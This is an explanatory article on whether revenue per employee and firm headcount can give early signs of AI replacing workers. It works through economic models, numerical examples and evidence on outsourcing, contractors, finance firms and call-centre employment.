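# Revenue per Employee and Firm Headcount as Leading Indicators of AI Automation

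## Labour substitution and leading indicators

Headcount is the number of people a firm employs directly, excluding contractors and its suppliers' staff. Revenue per employee is the firm's annual revenue divided by its headcount. Investors have long used both to compare how efficiently companies run. Since generative AI spread through offices, some investors, forecasters and companies have also treated them as early evidence that AI is doing work that people used to do. They also look for this evidence in the number of businesses with no employees and in the prices investors pay for stakes in very small startups.

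Labour substitution means that AI or another machine does tasks that people were paid to do, or that a firm would otherwise have hired people to do. The second case matters because it involves no layoffs. A leading indicator is a measure that reliably changes before the thing it is meant to predict.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper enters invoices, chases late payments, reconciles accounts and explains the results to the owner, and software may do the first task well but be unable to do the last. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) likewise describes a job as a combination of tasks, and an occupation as a combination of jobs with different mixes of tasks. Because AI acts on tasks and headcount measures jobs, automating tasks may not produce a matching change in headcount.

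AI can affect the demand for workers in three ways at once. It replaces labour in some tasks, makes workers better or faster at the tasks they keep (augmentation), and lowers the cost of what the firm sells, so customers buy more and the firm may need more people. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) add that technology also creates new tasks, which always raise the demand for labour. They broke down three decades of slowing employment growth in the United States and found faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. The same amount of automation can therefore go with rising or falling employment, depending on the strength of these other effects.

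Recent survey evidence is consistent with this. *AI and the American Workforce* (Palagashvili, 2026), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, cites a study of American firms that use AI. In that study, 44% of firms used AI to augment workers, 10% to replace tasks and 11% to create new tasks, and more than 95% reported no change in total employment. The figures come from managers, who may not know how many people their firms would have hired without AI.

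Automating 30% of the work need not cut jobs by 30%. For example, ten people in an office handle 1,000 insurance claims a month, 100 each. AI takes over the data entry and first drafts that used to fill 30% of their hours. How many people the office then needs depends on what else changes.

| What else changes | Staff time per claim (before = 1) | Claims a month | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
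| Nothing | 0.7 | 1,000 | 7 |
| Staff spend time checking the AI's drafts | 0.8 | 1,000 | 8 |
| Lower fees bring in 25% more claims | 0.7 | 1,250 | 8.75 |
| Staff check drafts and claims rise by 25% | 0.8 | 1,250 | 10 |

Without any checking, the office would need 43% more claims to keep all ten people busy (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). A price cut probably wouldn't bring in that many, because fees would fall by only 15% if wages make up half the office's costs and it passes on the whole saving.

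Jobs can also fall by more than 30%. Suppose four clerks each spent three quarters of the week on the automated work. AI now does the work of three people, and each clerk has a quarter of a job left. If the office sends the remaining work to an outside contractor, all four posts disappear. According to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), AI usually automates selected tasks, and a dedicated post disappears when the remaining human tasks are too few or too intermittent to sustain it.

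The tasks in a job often depend on one another, which the table ignores. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by the economist Alex Imas, gives the example of a cook who follows most but not all of the steps of a recipe, which is no use to the diner. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, represents this dependence by multiplying together the quality of every task. If a job has ten tasks and a person gets each one right 95% of the time, about 60% of the finished work is sound. If a machine does three of the tasks perfectly, that share rises to about 70%. An improvement in any of the seven human tasks is then worth about 17% more, so the worker becomes more valuable to the firm despite doing fewer of the tasks.

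*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who can move time freed by automation to the remaining tasks. In this model, labour income can rise under partial automation. Exposure indices, which score an occupation by adding up the tasks AI could do, will overstate job losses wherever tasks depend on one another. Automating one task also changes the return to automating the rest, so a firm may automate several tasks at once even if the technology improves smoothly. Payrolls could then stay flat for years before dropping in one step.

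Automation's effect on employment can also change over time. In *Partial Job Automation*, Mouton (2025) presents a model in which automating tasks both displaces and augments workers, and finds that it explains the historical link between office computers, wages and employment better than models that automate whole jobs. In the model, job losses and wage inequality come early and ease as the price of the machines falls. If AI follows the same course, an early fall in headcount would reflect real job losses but would be a poor guide to long-run employment.

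### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

The terms leading, coincident and lagging indicator come from the study of business cycles, the alternation of expansion and recession. Leading indicators have historically turned before the economy as a whole, coincident indicators at about the same time, and lagging indicators afterwards. The Conference Board, an American business research organisation, publishes an index of each kind for the US economy. Among the components it lists (The Conference Board, 2026), building permits for new housing are leading because a builder needs the permit before hiring a crew. The number of employees on payrolls is coincident. The average duration of unemployment is lagging because the people who have been out of work longest tend to find jobs well after a recovery has begun.

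Payroll employment, which is headcount summed over the economy, carries the largest weight in the coincident index. The lagging index includes the change in labour cost per unit of output in manufacturing. That cost is roughly wages divided by output per worker, so it is closely related to revenue per employee. The leading index includes share prices, which lends a little support to using startup valuations as a leading indicator, although an index of 500 large listed companies is very different from a private funding round for a firm of five. All these classifications concern recessions, and a measure that lags the business cycle could still lead something else.

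Even established leading indicators can be wrong. The Conference Board's *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project* describes the timing of its leading index as irregular and false signals as inevitable. It suggests that a fall of about 2.5% over six months, with declines in most of the ten components, is a more reliable warning of recession. The leading index fell by 2.6% in the first half of 2025 and by a further 1.3% in the six months to January 2026. The coincident index, however, was flat in the second half of 2025 and grew by 0.5% between January and July 2026, according to Fed Prime Rate's *Conference Board Leading Economic Index July 2026* (2026), which reproduces the Board's release.

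### The claim and an older view

This section examines the claim that rising revenue per employee, or flat headcount while sales grow, shows that AI is replacing labour, and does so before national employment statistics. The claim is appealing because revenue and headcount reflect what customers paid for and whom firms chose to employ. A benchmark score measures how a model performs on a set of test questions, and it can rise without any firm using the model for paid work. A company that relies on software instead of a support team is risking its own money on the software being good enough.

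The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz writes that a traditional company selling software by subscription might bring in $200,000 of recurring revenue per employee, while companies that let the product sell itself and add AI are approaching $500,000 to $1 million. He attributes the difference to AI handling customer acquisition, product development and support together. He does not extend this to software for large enterprises, where slow procurement and personal selling are hard to automate and competition keeps research teams large. In *Anthropic's IPO*, Lorica (2026) reports that Anthropic brought in over $6.6 million a year for each employee, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, and similarly takes this as an example of what a company built around AI can look like.

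Tunguz was more sceptical of revenue per employee a decade earlier. In *Revenue per Employee Benchmarks of Billion Dollar Companies*, Tunguz (2013) called it a lagging indicator of success, and a composite one affected by waves of hiring, the time new salespeople need to become productive, and the company's maturity. Across the listed software firms he examined, it had little correlation with total revenue (an R² of 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and almost none with market value (0.06). In *Benchmarking SaaS Startup Efficiency with Revenue per Employee Metrics*, Tunguz (2014) explained that the ratio lags because a company learns how additional employees affect revenue only after hiring them.

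Suppose a firm has 200 staff and $40 million in revenue, or $200,000 per employee. It hires 50 salespeople, and revenue per employee drops at once to $160,000. A year later the new staff have learned the product, revenue has reached $55 million, and revenue per employee is $220,000. That is a rise of 37.5% from the low point in a year, without automation replacing any workers.

The two views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different targets. In 2013, Tunguz asked whether revenue per employee predicts a company's success. The newer claim is about the economy, and holds that what happens first at a few firms will happen later at many. Revenue per employee could lag every decision inside a firm and still lead national unemployment, provided the firm is typical of those that will follow. The newer claim depends heavily on that condition, which a software company with no warehouses,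 patients or pupils may not meet.

### Three tests

Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, scored 122 American data series on six criteria: economic significance, statistical adequacy, conformity to past cycles, consistent timing, smoothness and prompt publication. They regarded economic significance as indispensable because they thought no one should rely on a series without an explanation for its behaviour, however good its record. Firm-level measures of AI's effect on work have a plausible explanation but almost no record. Each measure is judged here by three questions adapted from Moore and Shiskin's criteria.

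Revenue per employee can stay the same even when AI replaces workers. If the claims office in the earlier example cuts its staff from ten to seven and competition also forces its fees down by 30%, revenue and headcount fall in proportion. Revenue per employee does not change, even though the substitution is complete, because customers receive the gain as lower fees. Headcount can also miss substitution at growing firms, where AI may do the work of people the firm would otherwise have hired while the number of employees stays level or rises.

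A useful leading indicator of labour substitution should stay steady when no substitution is happening. *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators* (Zarnowitz, 1992) marked series down for "extra" movements that match no turn in the economy and so give false signals. Revenue per employee is prone to such movements. In Tunguz's 2014 sample of enterprise software companies, the ratio rose at nearly all of them over five years, long before generative AI, and he credited causes such as strong brands, larger contracts and more efficient selling. Changes in survey wording can also produce false movements. Palagashvili notes that the reported share of firms using AI jumped from 10% to 17% when the US Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function.

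False positives matter most when substitution is rare, because even a measure that detects almost every case can then be wrong about most of the firms it flags. At the rate in the survey above, ten of every 100 firms that use AI replace tasks with it. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue per employee rises at nine of those ten and, for other reasons, at half of the remaining 90. It would then rise at 54 firms, of which only nine, or one in six, would be replacing tasks with AI.

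How useful a leading indicator is depends on how early it moves and how soon the figure is published. Moore and Shiskin thought a series that came out five or six months late was of little use for judging a turn in the economy. American payroll statistics appear monthly, but many listed companies publish headcount only once a year, and private companies may not publish it at all. The research group Epoch AI compared revenue per employee at OpenAI and Anthropic with that of large technology companies. Its revenue figures were more recent than its staff figures, so it assumed that staffing had kept growing at its average rate over the previous six months. The latest movement in the ratio therefore comes partly from that assumption.

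A short record also makes any lead hard to measure. Moore and Shiskin found that the unemployment rate of married men turned an average of 15 months before business cycle peaks, but the series covered only two peaks, with leads of 19 and 11 months. The longer series, the unemployment rate for all workers, suggested a lead closer to four months. Generative AI has been in wide use for about four years and has no agreed turning points from which to measure a lead.

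Some measures may still give an earlier signal. Palagashvili suggests that, if AI makes it easier to work alone, an early sign could be an application for an employer identification number, the tax number a new business requests, rather than a layoff notice. People file these applications at the start of a venture, before it has any revenue from which to calculate revenue per employee.

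## What revenue per employee measures

Revenue per employee depends on how much of its product a firm makes itself, how well it pays its staff, and how it divides its income between staff and owners. Value added, which is revenue minus what a firm buys from other firms, separates these influences. Those purchases include outside services and compute, the processing capacity that runs AI models. A bakery that sells $1 million of bread a year and spends $400,000 on flour, energy and an accountant has value added of $600,000, which covers the staff's pay, the wear on the ovens and the owner's profit.

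### The parts of the ratio

Let R be revenue, L the number of employees and VA value added. Then:

R/L = (R/VA) × (VA/L)

R/VA is revenue per dollar of value added, and VA/L is value added per employee. The bakery's R/VA is about 1.67. If it employs ten people, its VA/L is $60,000, and the product of the two ratios is $100,000 of revenue per employee.

R/VA rises when a firm buys more from others and makes less itself. It is high at a supermarket, which buys nearly everything it sells, and not far above 1 at a law firm. The OECD's manual on measuring productivity notes that output per worker goes up when a firm outsources work and down when it takes the work back, even if skills and technology have not changed. Value added per worker is less sensitive to outsourcing, which reduces value added and staff together.

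VA/L splits further. The labour share, s, is the part of value added that goes to workers, so it equals average pay (w) times the number of employees, divided by value added. Rearranging gives:

VA/L = w/s

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) applies the same relation to a whole economy, where the wage equals the labour share times output per unit of labour. If the bakery pays an average of $45,000, its labour share is 75%, and $45,000 / 0.75 is again $60,000. The formula is an identity, so it holds whatever causes its terms to change, but it does not imply that a firm can raise value added per employee by paying more. If the bakery raises wages and nothing else changes, its labour share rises in proportion and VA/L stays at $60,000.

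Average pay here includes benefits and shares granted to staff. It is higher at firms with more skilled workers or longer hours. Hours alone can change revenue per employee a great deal. A shop that replaces 100 half-time cashiers with 50 full-time ones doubles it, although customers get as many hours of service as before.

The labour share falls when more of the firm's income goes to the owners of machines, software or a valuable brand. In the United States it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to figures that Autor and Kausik cite. At any given level of pay, that fall alone raises value added per worker by 16%. All of it happened before generative AI. Economists have variously attributed it to technology, globalisation, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change.

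Automation tends to change both pay and the labour share. *Automation, Labor Share, and Productivity* (2023) compares manufacturing plants by an index of their installed technology. Plants with a 1% higher index have 0.12–0.14% more output per production worker, 0.08–0.09% higher pay and a 0.04–0.08% lower labour share. Higher pay therefore accounts for more than half of the difference in output per worker. The newsletter econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, gives the identity in growth rates: the change in the labour share equals pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. If pay grows by 4% and the labour share falls by 2%, value added per worker in current dollars grows by about 6%.

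Prices matter too, because revenue and value added are both sums of money. A worker who makes the same number of chairs adds more value if the chairs sell for more. In *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, Kehrig and Vincent (2020) compared the fifth of plants with the lowest labour share in each American manufacturing industry with the other plants. Pay was about the same in both groups. Among plants with usable price data, the low-share group had 69% higher sales per worker and charged 21% more for the same narrowly defined products. The higher prices account for over a third of the gap in sales per worker.

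### Three ways to reach $333,000

Suppose a firm has revenue of $100 million and 500 employees, so $200,000 each. It pays them an average of $100,000 and buys $30 million of goods and services from other firms. Its revenue per employee could rise by two thirds, to about $333,000, in any of these ways:

- It moves 200 jobs to a contractor, which charges $18 million a year and uses 200 people to do the same work.
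- AI does the work of 200 employees, and the firm pays an AI company $6 million a year for it.
- Demand grows, and the same 500 people serve two thirds more customers. Revenue reaches $167 million, and purchases rise in proportion.

| | Before | Contractor | AI | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ million) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 167 |
| Employees | 500 | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| Revenue per employee ($) | 200,000 | 333,000 | 333,000 | 333,000 |
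| Purchases other than AI ($ million) | 30 | 48 | 30 | 50 |
| Payments for AI ($ million) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Value added ($ million) | 70 | 52 | 64 | 117 |
| Value added per employee ($) | 140,000 | 173,000 | 213,000 | 233,000 |
| Labour share | 71% | 58% | 47% | 43% |
| Hours worked, including the contractor's staff (thousands) | 900 | 900 | 540 | 900 |

Revenue per employee is the same in all three cases, and headcount is the same with the contractor as with AI. In the other rows, purchased services jump when the firm uses a contractor, while a bill for AI appears and total hours fall when AI does the work.

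Value added per employee is a better guide than revenue per employee but not a complete one. It rises by 24% in the contractor case although the same number of people do the same work. The firm's profit rises from $20 million to $22 million and is divided by 300 employees instead of 500. A labour share that counts only the firm's own employees falls for the same reason. Kehrig and Vincent reduced this problem by counting leased workers' pay as a labour cost and subtracting contract work from value added.

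Neither measure would show that a contractor used AI. If the contractor needed only 80 people to do the work of 200, its client's accounts would look the same as in the contractor column, and the change would appear only in the contractor's own hours.

Growth in demand can also hide substitution. In the example, hours per customer fall by 40% in both the AI and the demand columns. If the product is software that costs little to copy, the firm in the demand column can serve more customers without automating any work. But it may instead have met the extra demand by using AI for work that would otherwise have required 333 new employees. Spending on AI in the demand column would be the first reason to suspect this.

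A rise in revenue per employee caused by higher demand may also be temporary. Kehrig and Vincent followed plants over the five years before they joined the low-labour-share group. Value added grew about 57% more at these plants than at others, while employment grew no faster. Their labour share fell by 18 percentage points relative to other plants, then recovered about 15 points over the next five years. Kehrig and Vincent attribute this mainly to shifts in demand, because these plants' prices rose, whereas better technology should have lowered them.

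Outsiders can rarely fill in such a table for a real firm, and payments to AI companies are especially hard to find. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, found no clear relationship between AI adoption and spending on equipment and buildings among large American companies. They suggest that most of these companies use AI through cloud services or programming interfaces (APIs) that connect their software to another company's model, in which case the cost would be recorded under general operating expenses.

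Value added also depends on how a firm gets its AI. If the firm in the example ran the AI on its own servers, the $6 million would be depreciation, the servers' yearly loss in value. Depreciation isn't subtracted when calculating value added, so value added would stay at $70 million, or $233,000 per employee instead of $213,000.

### Numerators and denominators

Researchers and companies divide different kinds of revenue by different counts of staff. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025), which covers more than 3,000 listed Chinese firms, defines labour productivity as revenue from a firm's main business divided by the number of employees at the end of the year. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), a framework for Canadian firms, uses the same term for revenue minus purchases, adjusted for price changes in each industry and divided by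 a measure of labour averaged over the year.

The date of the staff count matters most when headcount changes quickly. Suppose the firm in the example lays off 200 people on 15 December. Dividing its $100 million revenue by the 300 employees left at year-end gives $333,000 per employee. Dividing by the year's average staff of about 491 gives $204,000. The first figure is misleading because 500 people earned nearly all of that revenue, and no one yet knows whether 300 can do the same next year. A jump in the ratio on the day of the layoffs may therefore be a misleading early sign of substitution.

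At a growing firm, a year-end count instead lowers the ratio. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee in the 12 months to 30 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that its workforce grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on that date. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that $26.1 billion was 74% of Anthropic's revenue over those 12 months, which puts the total at about $35 billion. Dividing that by 5,300 gives $6.6 million, so Anthropic must have used the staff count at the end of the period. If the workforce grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 3,400 over the year, and the ratio would be about $10 million.

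Revenue per employee can also be calculated from run-rate revenue, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in May, or $8.9 million per employee even with the larger September workforce. A run rate is more current than past revenue, but it assumes that customers will keep buying at the latest pace, and at a fast-growing company it depends heavily on the period chosen. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a broker of shares in private companies, gives first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, which leaves about $11.5 billion for the second quarter. Scaled up to a year, the first quarter gives $19 billion and the second gives $46 billion.

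Revenue per employee can differ between sources even for a company with finalized accounts. Epoch AI calculated $5.1 million per employee for the chipmaker Nvidia from the company's annual report, while figures from Forbes gave $4.4 million. That 16% gap is as large as many of the yearly changes that people take as evidence of automation.

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of delivering the product. Some companies, including the payments firm Block, prefer to report gross profit per employee. Gross profit excludes payments that pass through the firm and, at an AI company, the cost of running models for customers. It differs from value added because it usually deducts the pay of support staff, who are employees, and does not deduct purchases such as advertising and outside legal services.

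The choice between revenue and value added as the numerator matters most at firms that spend heavily on compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel. If it bought all of that compute from other firms, its value added was at most 45% of its revenue. Its value added per employee would then be less than half of its revenue per employee.

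A survey of software companies by the investment bank KeyBanc suggests that building a firm around AI does not necessarily raise revenue per employee. According to EconoTimes' *AI-First Software Firms Grow Faster, But Embedded AI Leads on Margins* (2026), AI-first companies' recurring revenue grew faster than other software companies' in 2025, but they had less of it per employee. Their median operating margin, before depreciation and amortisation, was −12%. Fast-growing companies hire ahead of sales, which could partly explain both the lower revenue per employee and the negative margin.

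### Finance: more assets, less revenue per employee

In finance, AI use has been associated with a rise in one measure of output per employee and a fall in another. *From Clerks to Agentic AI* (Yu and Li, 2026) studied five large American institutions: Bank of America, BNY Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, S&P Global and State Street. To score each company's exposure to AI, it counted terms such as "machine learning" and "workflow automation" in annual filings, gave more weight to direct mentions of AI, and divided by the length of the filing. It then tested whether revenue, assets under management (the investments a firm looks after for clients) and labour expense, each per employee, changed as the score rose. The test controlled for permanent differences between the companies and for events that affected all of them in the same year.

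| Outcome, per employee | Coefficient on AI exposure | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −0.0535 | 0.0117 |
| Assets under management | 0.5843 | 0.1646 |
| Labour expense | 0.0107 | 0.0219 |

The outcomes are in logarithms, so the coefficients are close to proportional changes. Yu and Li treat a rise of 0.1 above a company's 2015–2017 average as the start of substantive AI activity. A rise of that size is associated with about 6% more assets per employee and 0.5% less revenue per employee. At a firm that earns its revenue from management fees, this would mean about 6% less revenue for each dollar it manages. Falling fees or clients moving to cheap index funds would produce this pattern. Rising share prices can also increase the assets a firm manages without any change in the work its staff do.

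Revenue per employee alone would suggest that AI had done nothing for these companies or had made them slightly less efficient, while assets per employee alone would suggest a large gain. Neither ratio shows whether AI replaced anyone. Labour expense per employee is average pay, which would stay the same if a bank dismissed a fifth of its staff at every level. The flat labour expense therefore does not establish Yu and Li's inference that firms do not respond to automation by quickly cutting labour costs. Together with the fall in revenue per employee, it implies that labour costs took a slightly larger share of revenue as AI exposure rose.

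The study has only about 50 observations, from five companies over about a decade. Its standard errors ignore correlation in each company's results from year to year, so they probably understate the uncertainty. Yu and Li call the results descriptive and point out that the filings show how much a company discusses AI, which may differ from how much it uses AI.

Another comparison covered groups of financial firms over a much longer period. Relative to the years before computerisation, the coefficient for revenue per employee was 1.41 in the computer era (1985–2000), 2.05 in the index-investing era (2000–2015) and 2.37 in the AI era (since 2015). Close to nine tenths of the increase therefore came before the AI era.

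Yu, Fleming and colleagues studied a larger sample of 510 S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2025. They used a language model to score each company's AI adoption from 1 to 5 based on its annual filings. Companies that had adopted AI more deeply did not have consistently higher revenue per employee. Among technology companies, however, net profit averaged 17.4% of revenue at the highest level of adoption and 14.4% at the lowest. One possible explanation they give for the revenue per employee result is that, outside technology, companies with less productive staff may be more eager to adopt AI. Low revenue per employee would then be partly a cause of AI adoption, which could hide a real gain from AI.

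### When the ratio falls as AI replaces workers

Revenue per employee falls when revenue shrinks by a larger proportion than headcount. Falling prices can cause this, but passing on wage savings is not enough by itself. Suppose AI replaces 200 of the 500 employees in the worked example at no cost, and competition forces the firm to pass on the whole saving. The wage bill falls by $20 million, so revenue falls to $80 million. Revenue per employee for the remaining 300 people is then $267,000, a third higher than at the start. Revenue would have to drop below $60 million for the ratio to fall below its original $200,000.

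Revenue per employee could fall if customers started using AI to do some of the work themselves. If the firm lost a third of its remaining business this way, revenue would fall to $53 million, and revenue per employee would be $178,000 until the firm cut more staff. New competitors that never had the old costs could have the same effect. In both cases the ratio falls even though AI is replacing labour faster than in the simple example.

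*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a related reason to expect little extra revenue. In its model of a competitive industry, customer spending depends on workers' incomes, not on how much the industry produces. When AI raises output per task, prices fall in proportion and the industry's total revenue stays the same. One firm can still gain revenue by automating, but only by taking it from rivals. Industry-wide revenue per employee can therefore rise only if headcount falls, and it rises less if laid-off workers spend less. In real industries, unlike in the model, lower prices can attract new spending from elsewhere in the economy.

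The ratio can also fall when AI replaces outside workers. Suppose the original firm, with 500 employees, pays a contractor $15 million a year for the work of 150 people. It cancels the contract, hires 30 people to do the same work with AI, and pays $2 million for the AI. The total number of people doing the firm's work drops from 650 to 530. Revenue per employee falls from $200,000 to $189,000 because the firm's own headcount rises. Value added per employee rises from $140,000 to $157,000 because the firm buys less from outside.

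## Outsourcing and the precedents from the software era

Revenue per employee rose at many companies before generative AI existed. Some moved work from employees to contractors, and others sold software, which a firm can supply to millions more customers without hiring in proportion. Both practices continue, so either could explain a rise today. Older records give an idea of how large their effects can be.

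### Cleaners, guards and canteen staff

Germany has unusually good evidence on outsourcing because employers must report every employee's occupation and pay to the social security system. Goldschmidt and Schmieder (2016), in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing*, used these records to follow cleaning, security, logistics and food workers from 1975 onwards. That year, about 82% of retail sites with more than 100 workers employed a cleaner. By 2009 only about 20% did, although the shops presumably still needed cleaning.

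Meanwhile, the share of cleaners who worked for cleaning companies rose from about 10% to almost 40%. Temp agencies and contractors in cleaning, security and logistics employed 2% of West German workers in 1975 and almost 8% in 2008. The number of people in those three occupations stayed roughly constant. Revenue per employee would therefore have risen at the client firms even though about as many people were doing the work.

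Goldschmidt and Schmieder also identified about 1,000 cases in which a site handed a whole team to a contractor. They looked for groups of ten or more workers who left the same site in the same year and appeared together at a catering, cleaning, security or logistics firm. The site had to have at least 50 employees and stay open, and the group had to be less than 30% of its staff. The sites did not hire replacements. Most of these workers probably went on doing the same job in the same building.

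The carmaker Daimler did something similar in 2005, when it moved several of its canteens into a subsidiary, which it later sold in parts. While Daimler owned the subsidiary, the canteen staff would have been included in the group's headcount but not in the parent company's. A parent company's published headcount can therefore fall without anyone leaving the group.

The outsourced teams' pay fell by about 10% relative to similar workers who stayed in-house, but they worked as many days a year as before. Goldschmidt and Schmieder attribute the loss to the wage premium that many large employers pay all their staff, including the lowest paid. A contractor does not have to pay this premium, so a firm can cut costs by outsourcing even if technology does not change.

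Outsourcing low-paid work also raises a firm's average pay. Suppose a bank has 900 office staff who earn €60,000 and 100 cleaners and guards who earn €25,000. If it outsources the second group, revenue per employee rises by 11% and average pay by 6%, from €56,500 to €60,000. An analyst might conclude that the bank's workers had become more skilled and productive, although none of them had changed how they worked.

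Goldschmidt and Schmieder chose these occupations partly because the work had changed little over three decades. Many accountants and phone operators also moved to service firms, but total employment in those jobs fell at the same time. This makes outsourcing much harder to separate from automation in those jobs, which are closer than cleaning to the work that generative AI can do.

*The Changing Nature of Work*, the introduction to a volume of research papers, reports Matthew Dey and Susan Houseman's estimates for contract workers in core manufacturing occupations in the United States. Contract workers' share of these jobs rose from 1.7% in 1990 to 5.8% in 1997 and 10% in 2015. The shift to contract workers explains more than 22% of the fall in core manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2018, but only 10% of the fall after 1997.

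If output and the total workforce had stayed the same, the rise from 1.7% to 10% would have increased output per direct employee by about 9% over 25 years, or a third of 1% a year. Outsourcing at that pace is too slow to cause a sudden jump in the ratio across a whole sector, but a single firm can transfer a tenth of its staff in one day.

### Producers without factories

Some firms outsource the manufacture of the goods they sell. *Factoryless Goods Producing Firms* (Bernard and Fort, 2015) examines American companies that own no factories in the United States but design their own products and either manage production or pay contract manufacturers to carry it out. Apple is the best-known example, with other firms in China and elsewhere making the vast majority of its products. The British company Dyson first built its vacuum cleaners in England, then moved all of that production to an outside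 manufacturer in Malaysia and kept several hundred research and other staff at home.

Bernard and Fort found 13,500 such firms among American wholesalers in 2007, about 12% of those they could classify. About 4,900 of these already existed in 1992, when they had an average of 9.4 manufacturing workers each, compared with 1.5 at other wholesalers. The average fell to 6.2 in 1997 and 3.1 in 2002. It was zero in 2007 because the definition excludes any firm that still had a factory.

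In 1992, manufacturing workers were about 16% of the staff at these firms. Removing them without losing any sales would raise revenue per employee by about 19%. Some of these workers may not have lost their jobs to a contractor, because firms may also have closed a product line or sold a plant. Bernard and Fort expect today's factoryless producers to include both former manufacturers and firms that never had a factory.

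Factoryless producers have lower revenue per employee than other wholesalers, at about $368,000 compared with about $455,000, based on average sales and staff numbers. Ordinary wholesalers buy finished goods and resell them, so more of their revenue goes to suppliers. Among importers, imports were worth 86% of wholesale sales at ordinary wholesalers and 38% at factoryless producers.

*The Changing Firm and Country Boundaries of US Manufacturers* (Fort, 2023) finds that factoryless producers are becoming more important and rely increasingly on foreign suppliers. They also employ a relatively high share of knowledge workers in the United States. A firm that moves in this direction will therefore tend to have fewer employees, higher average pay and higher revenue per employee, as an automating firm might.

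### Google's contractors

In March 2019, Google had roughly 121,000 temps and contractors and 102,000 full-time employees, according to an internal document that The New York Times obtained (article reprinted by the NZ Herald). Revenue per employee was therefore about 2.2 times revenue per worker counting temps and contractors. Some contractors may have worked part-time or for only a few months, which would make the gap smaller if measured by hours worked.

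A former Google employee told the newspaper that temps and contractors had been about a third of the workforce a decade earlier. In 2019 they were 54%. If that recollection is accurate, the shift would have raised revenue per employee by about 46% even if revenue per worker, including temps and contractors, had stayed the same. Much of Google's growth in this period came from advertising sales, so outsourcing was only one influence on revenue per employee.

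The contractors' jobs ranged from reviewing content to testing software, at $16 to $125 an hour. On one project to improve speech recognition, a team of about 250 people, mostly contractors and many with doctorates in linguistics, labelled data to train Google's software. Google's headcount therefore left out some of the people whose work went into an AI product.

Investors closely follow headcount at large technology companies, and hiring contractors keeps the official figure low, according to a 2018 Bloomberg report in the Star Tribune. Google has said that it does not hire contractors simply to save money. Its website describes them as part of its "extended workforce" and says they have never been Google employees. The trade publication DCD estimates that there are roughly 130,000–150,000 of them but adds that nobody is sure. Without a regular count, outsiders cannot tell how much of any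 change in Google's revenue per employee comes from contractors. The same problem affects businesses with no employees, which may also pay contractors.

### When the supplier's jobs disappear

As with the contractor in the three-way example, AI can replace a supplier's staff without changing the client's headcount. Suppose an airline has 1,000 employees and revenue of $300 million, and pays a call-centre company $8 million a year for 400 agents to answer its customers' calls. AI then starts handling half of the calls. Either the call-centre company installs it and lowers its fee, or the airline buys a chatbot and halves the contract.

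| | Before | Call centre installs AI | Airline buys a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline's employees | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Airline's revenue per employee ($) | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Airline's spending on support and AI ($ million) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Call-centre agents | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Call centre's revenue per agent ($) | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |

The call centre loses 200 jobs in both cases, but the airline's headcount and revenue per employee stay the same, and its value added per employee rises by only $2,000. If the airline buys the chatbot, the call centre's revenue per agent also stays the same, because its staff and revenue fall in proportion. The call centre's headcount is the only one of these employment figures that shows the loss.

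Call centres are therefore a sensible place to look for early signs of substitution. According to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, employment in call centres worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The peak came 13 months after the release of ChatGPT. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show employment lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the largest.

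The decline in call-centre employment began in high-income countries. Offshoring could explain a fall there but not in the worldwide total. A general slump in office work is also unlikely to be the cause in middle-income countries. Call-centre employment there moved in line with other office and administrative jobs before ChatGPT, but has since stalled or fallen while the rest of white-collar work has kept growing. But timing alone cannot separate the effect of chatbots from other causes, such as customers using self-service websites and apps more. Call-centre operators' savings plans don't isolate the effect of AI either. TP, one of the largest operators, aims to save €150–170 million a year through a programme that combines AI with other cost cuts.

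Outsourcing employment has continued to grow in the Philippines. The industry association's contact-centre segment added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7% to 1.68 million, according to economist JC Punongbayan's Straits Times column, *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). South Africa added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in its 2025/26 financial year, according to industry figures reported in Mzekandaba's *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (2026).

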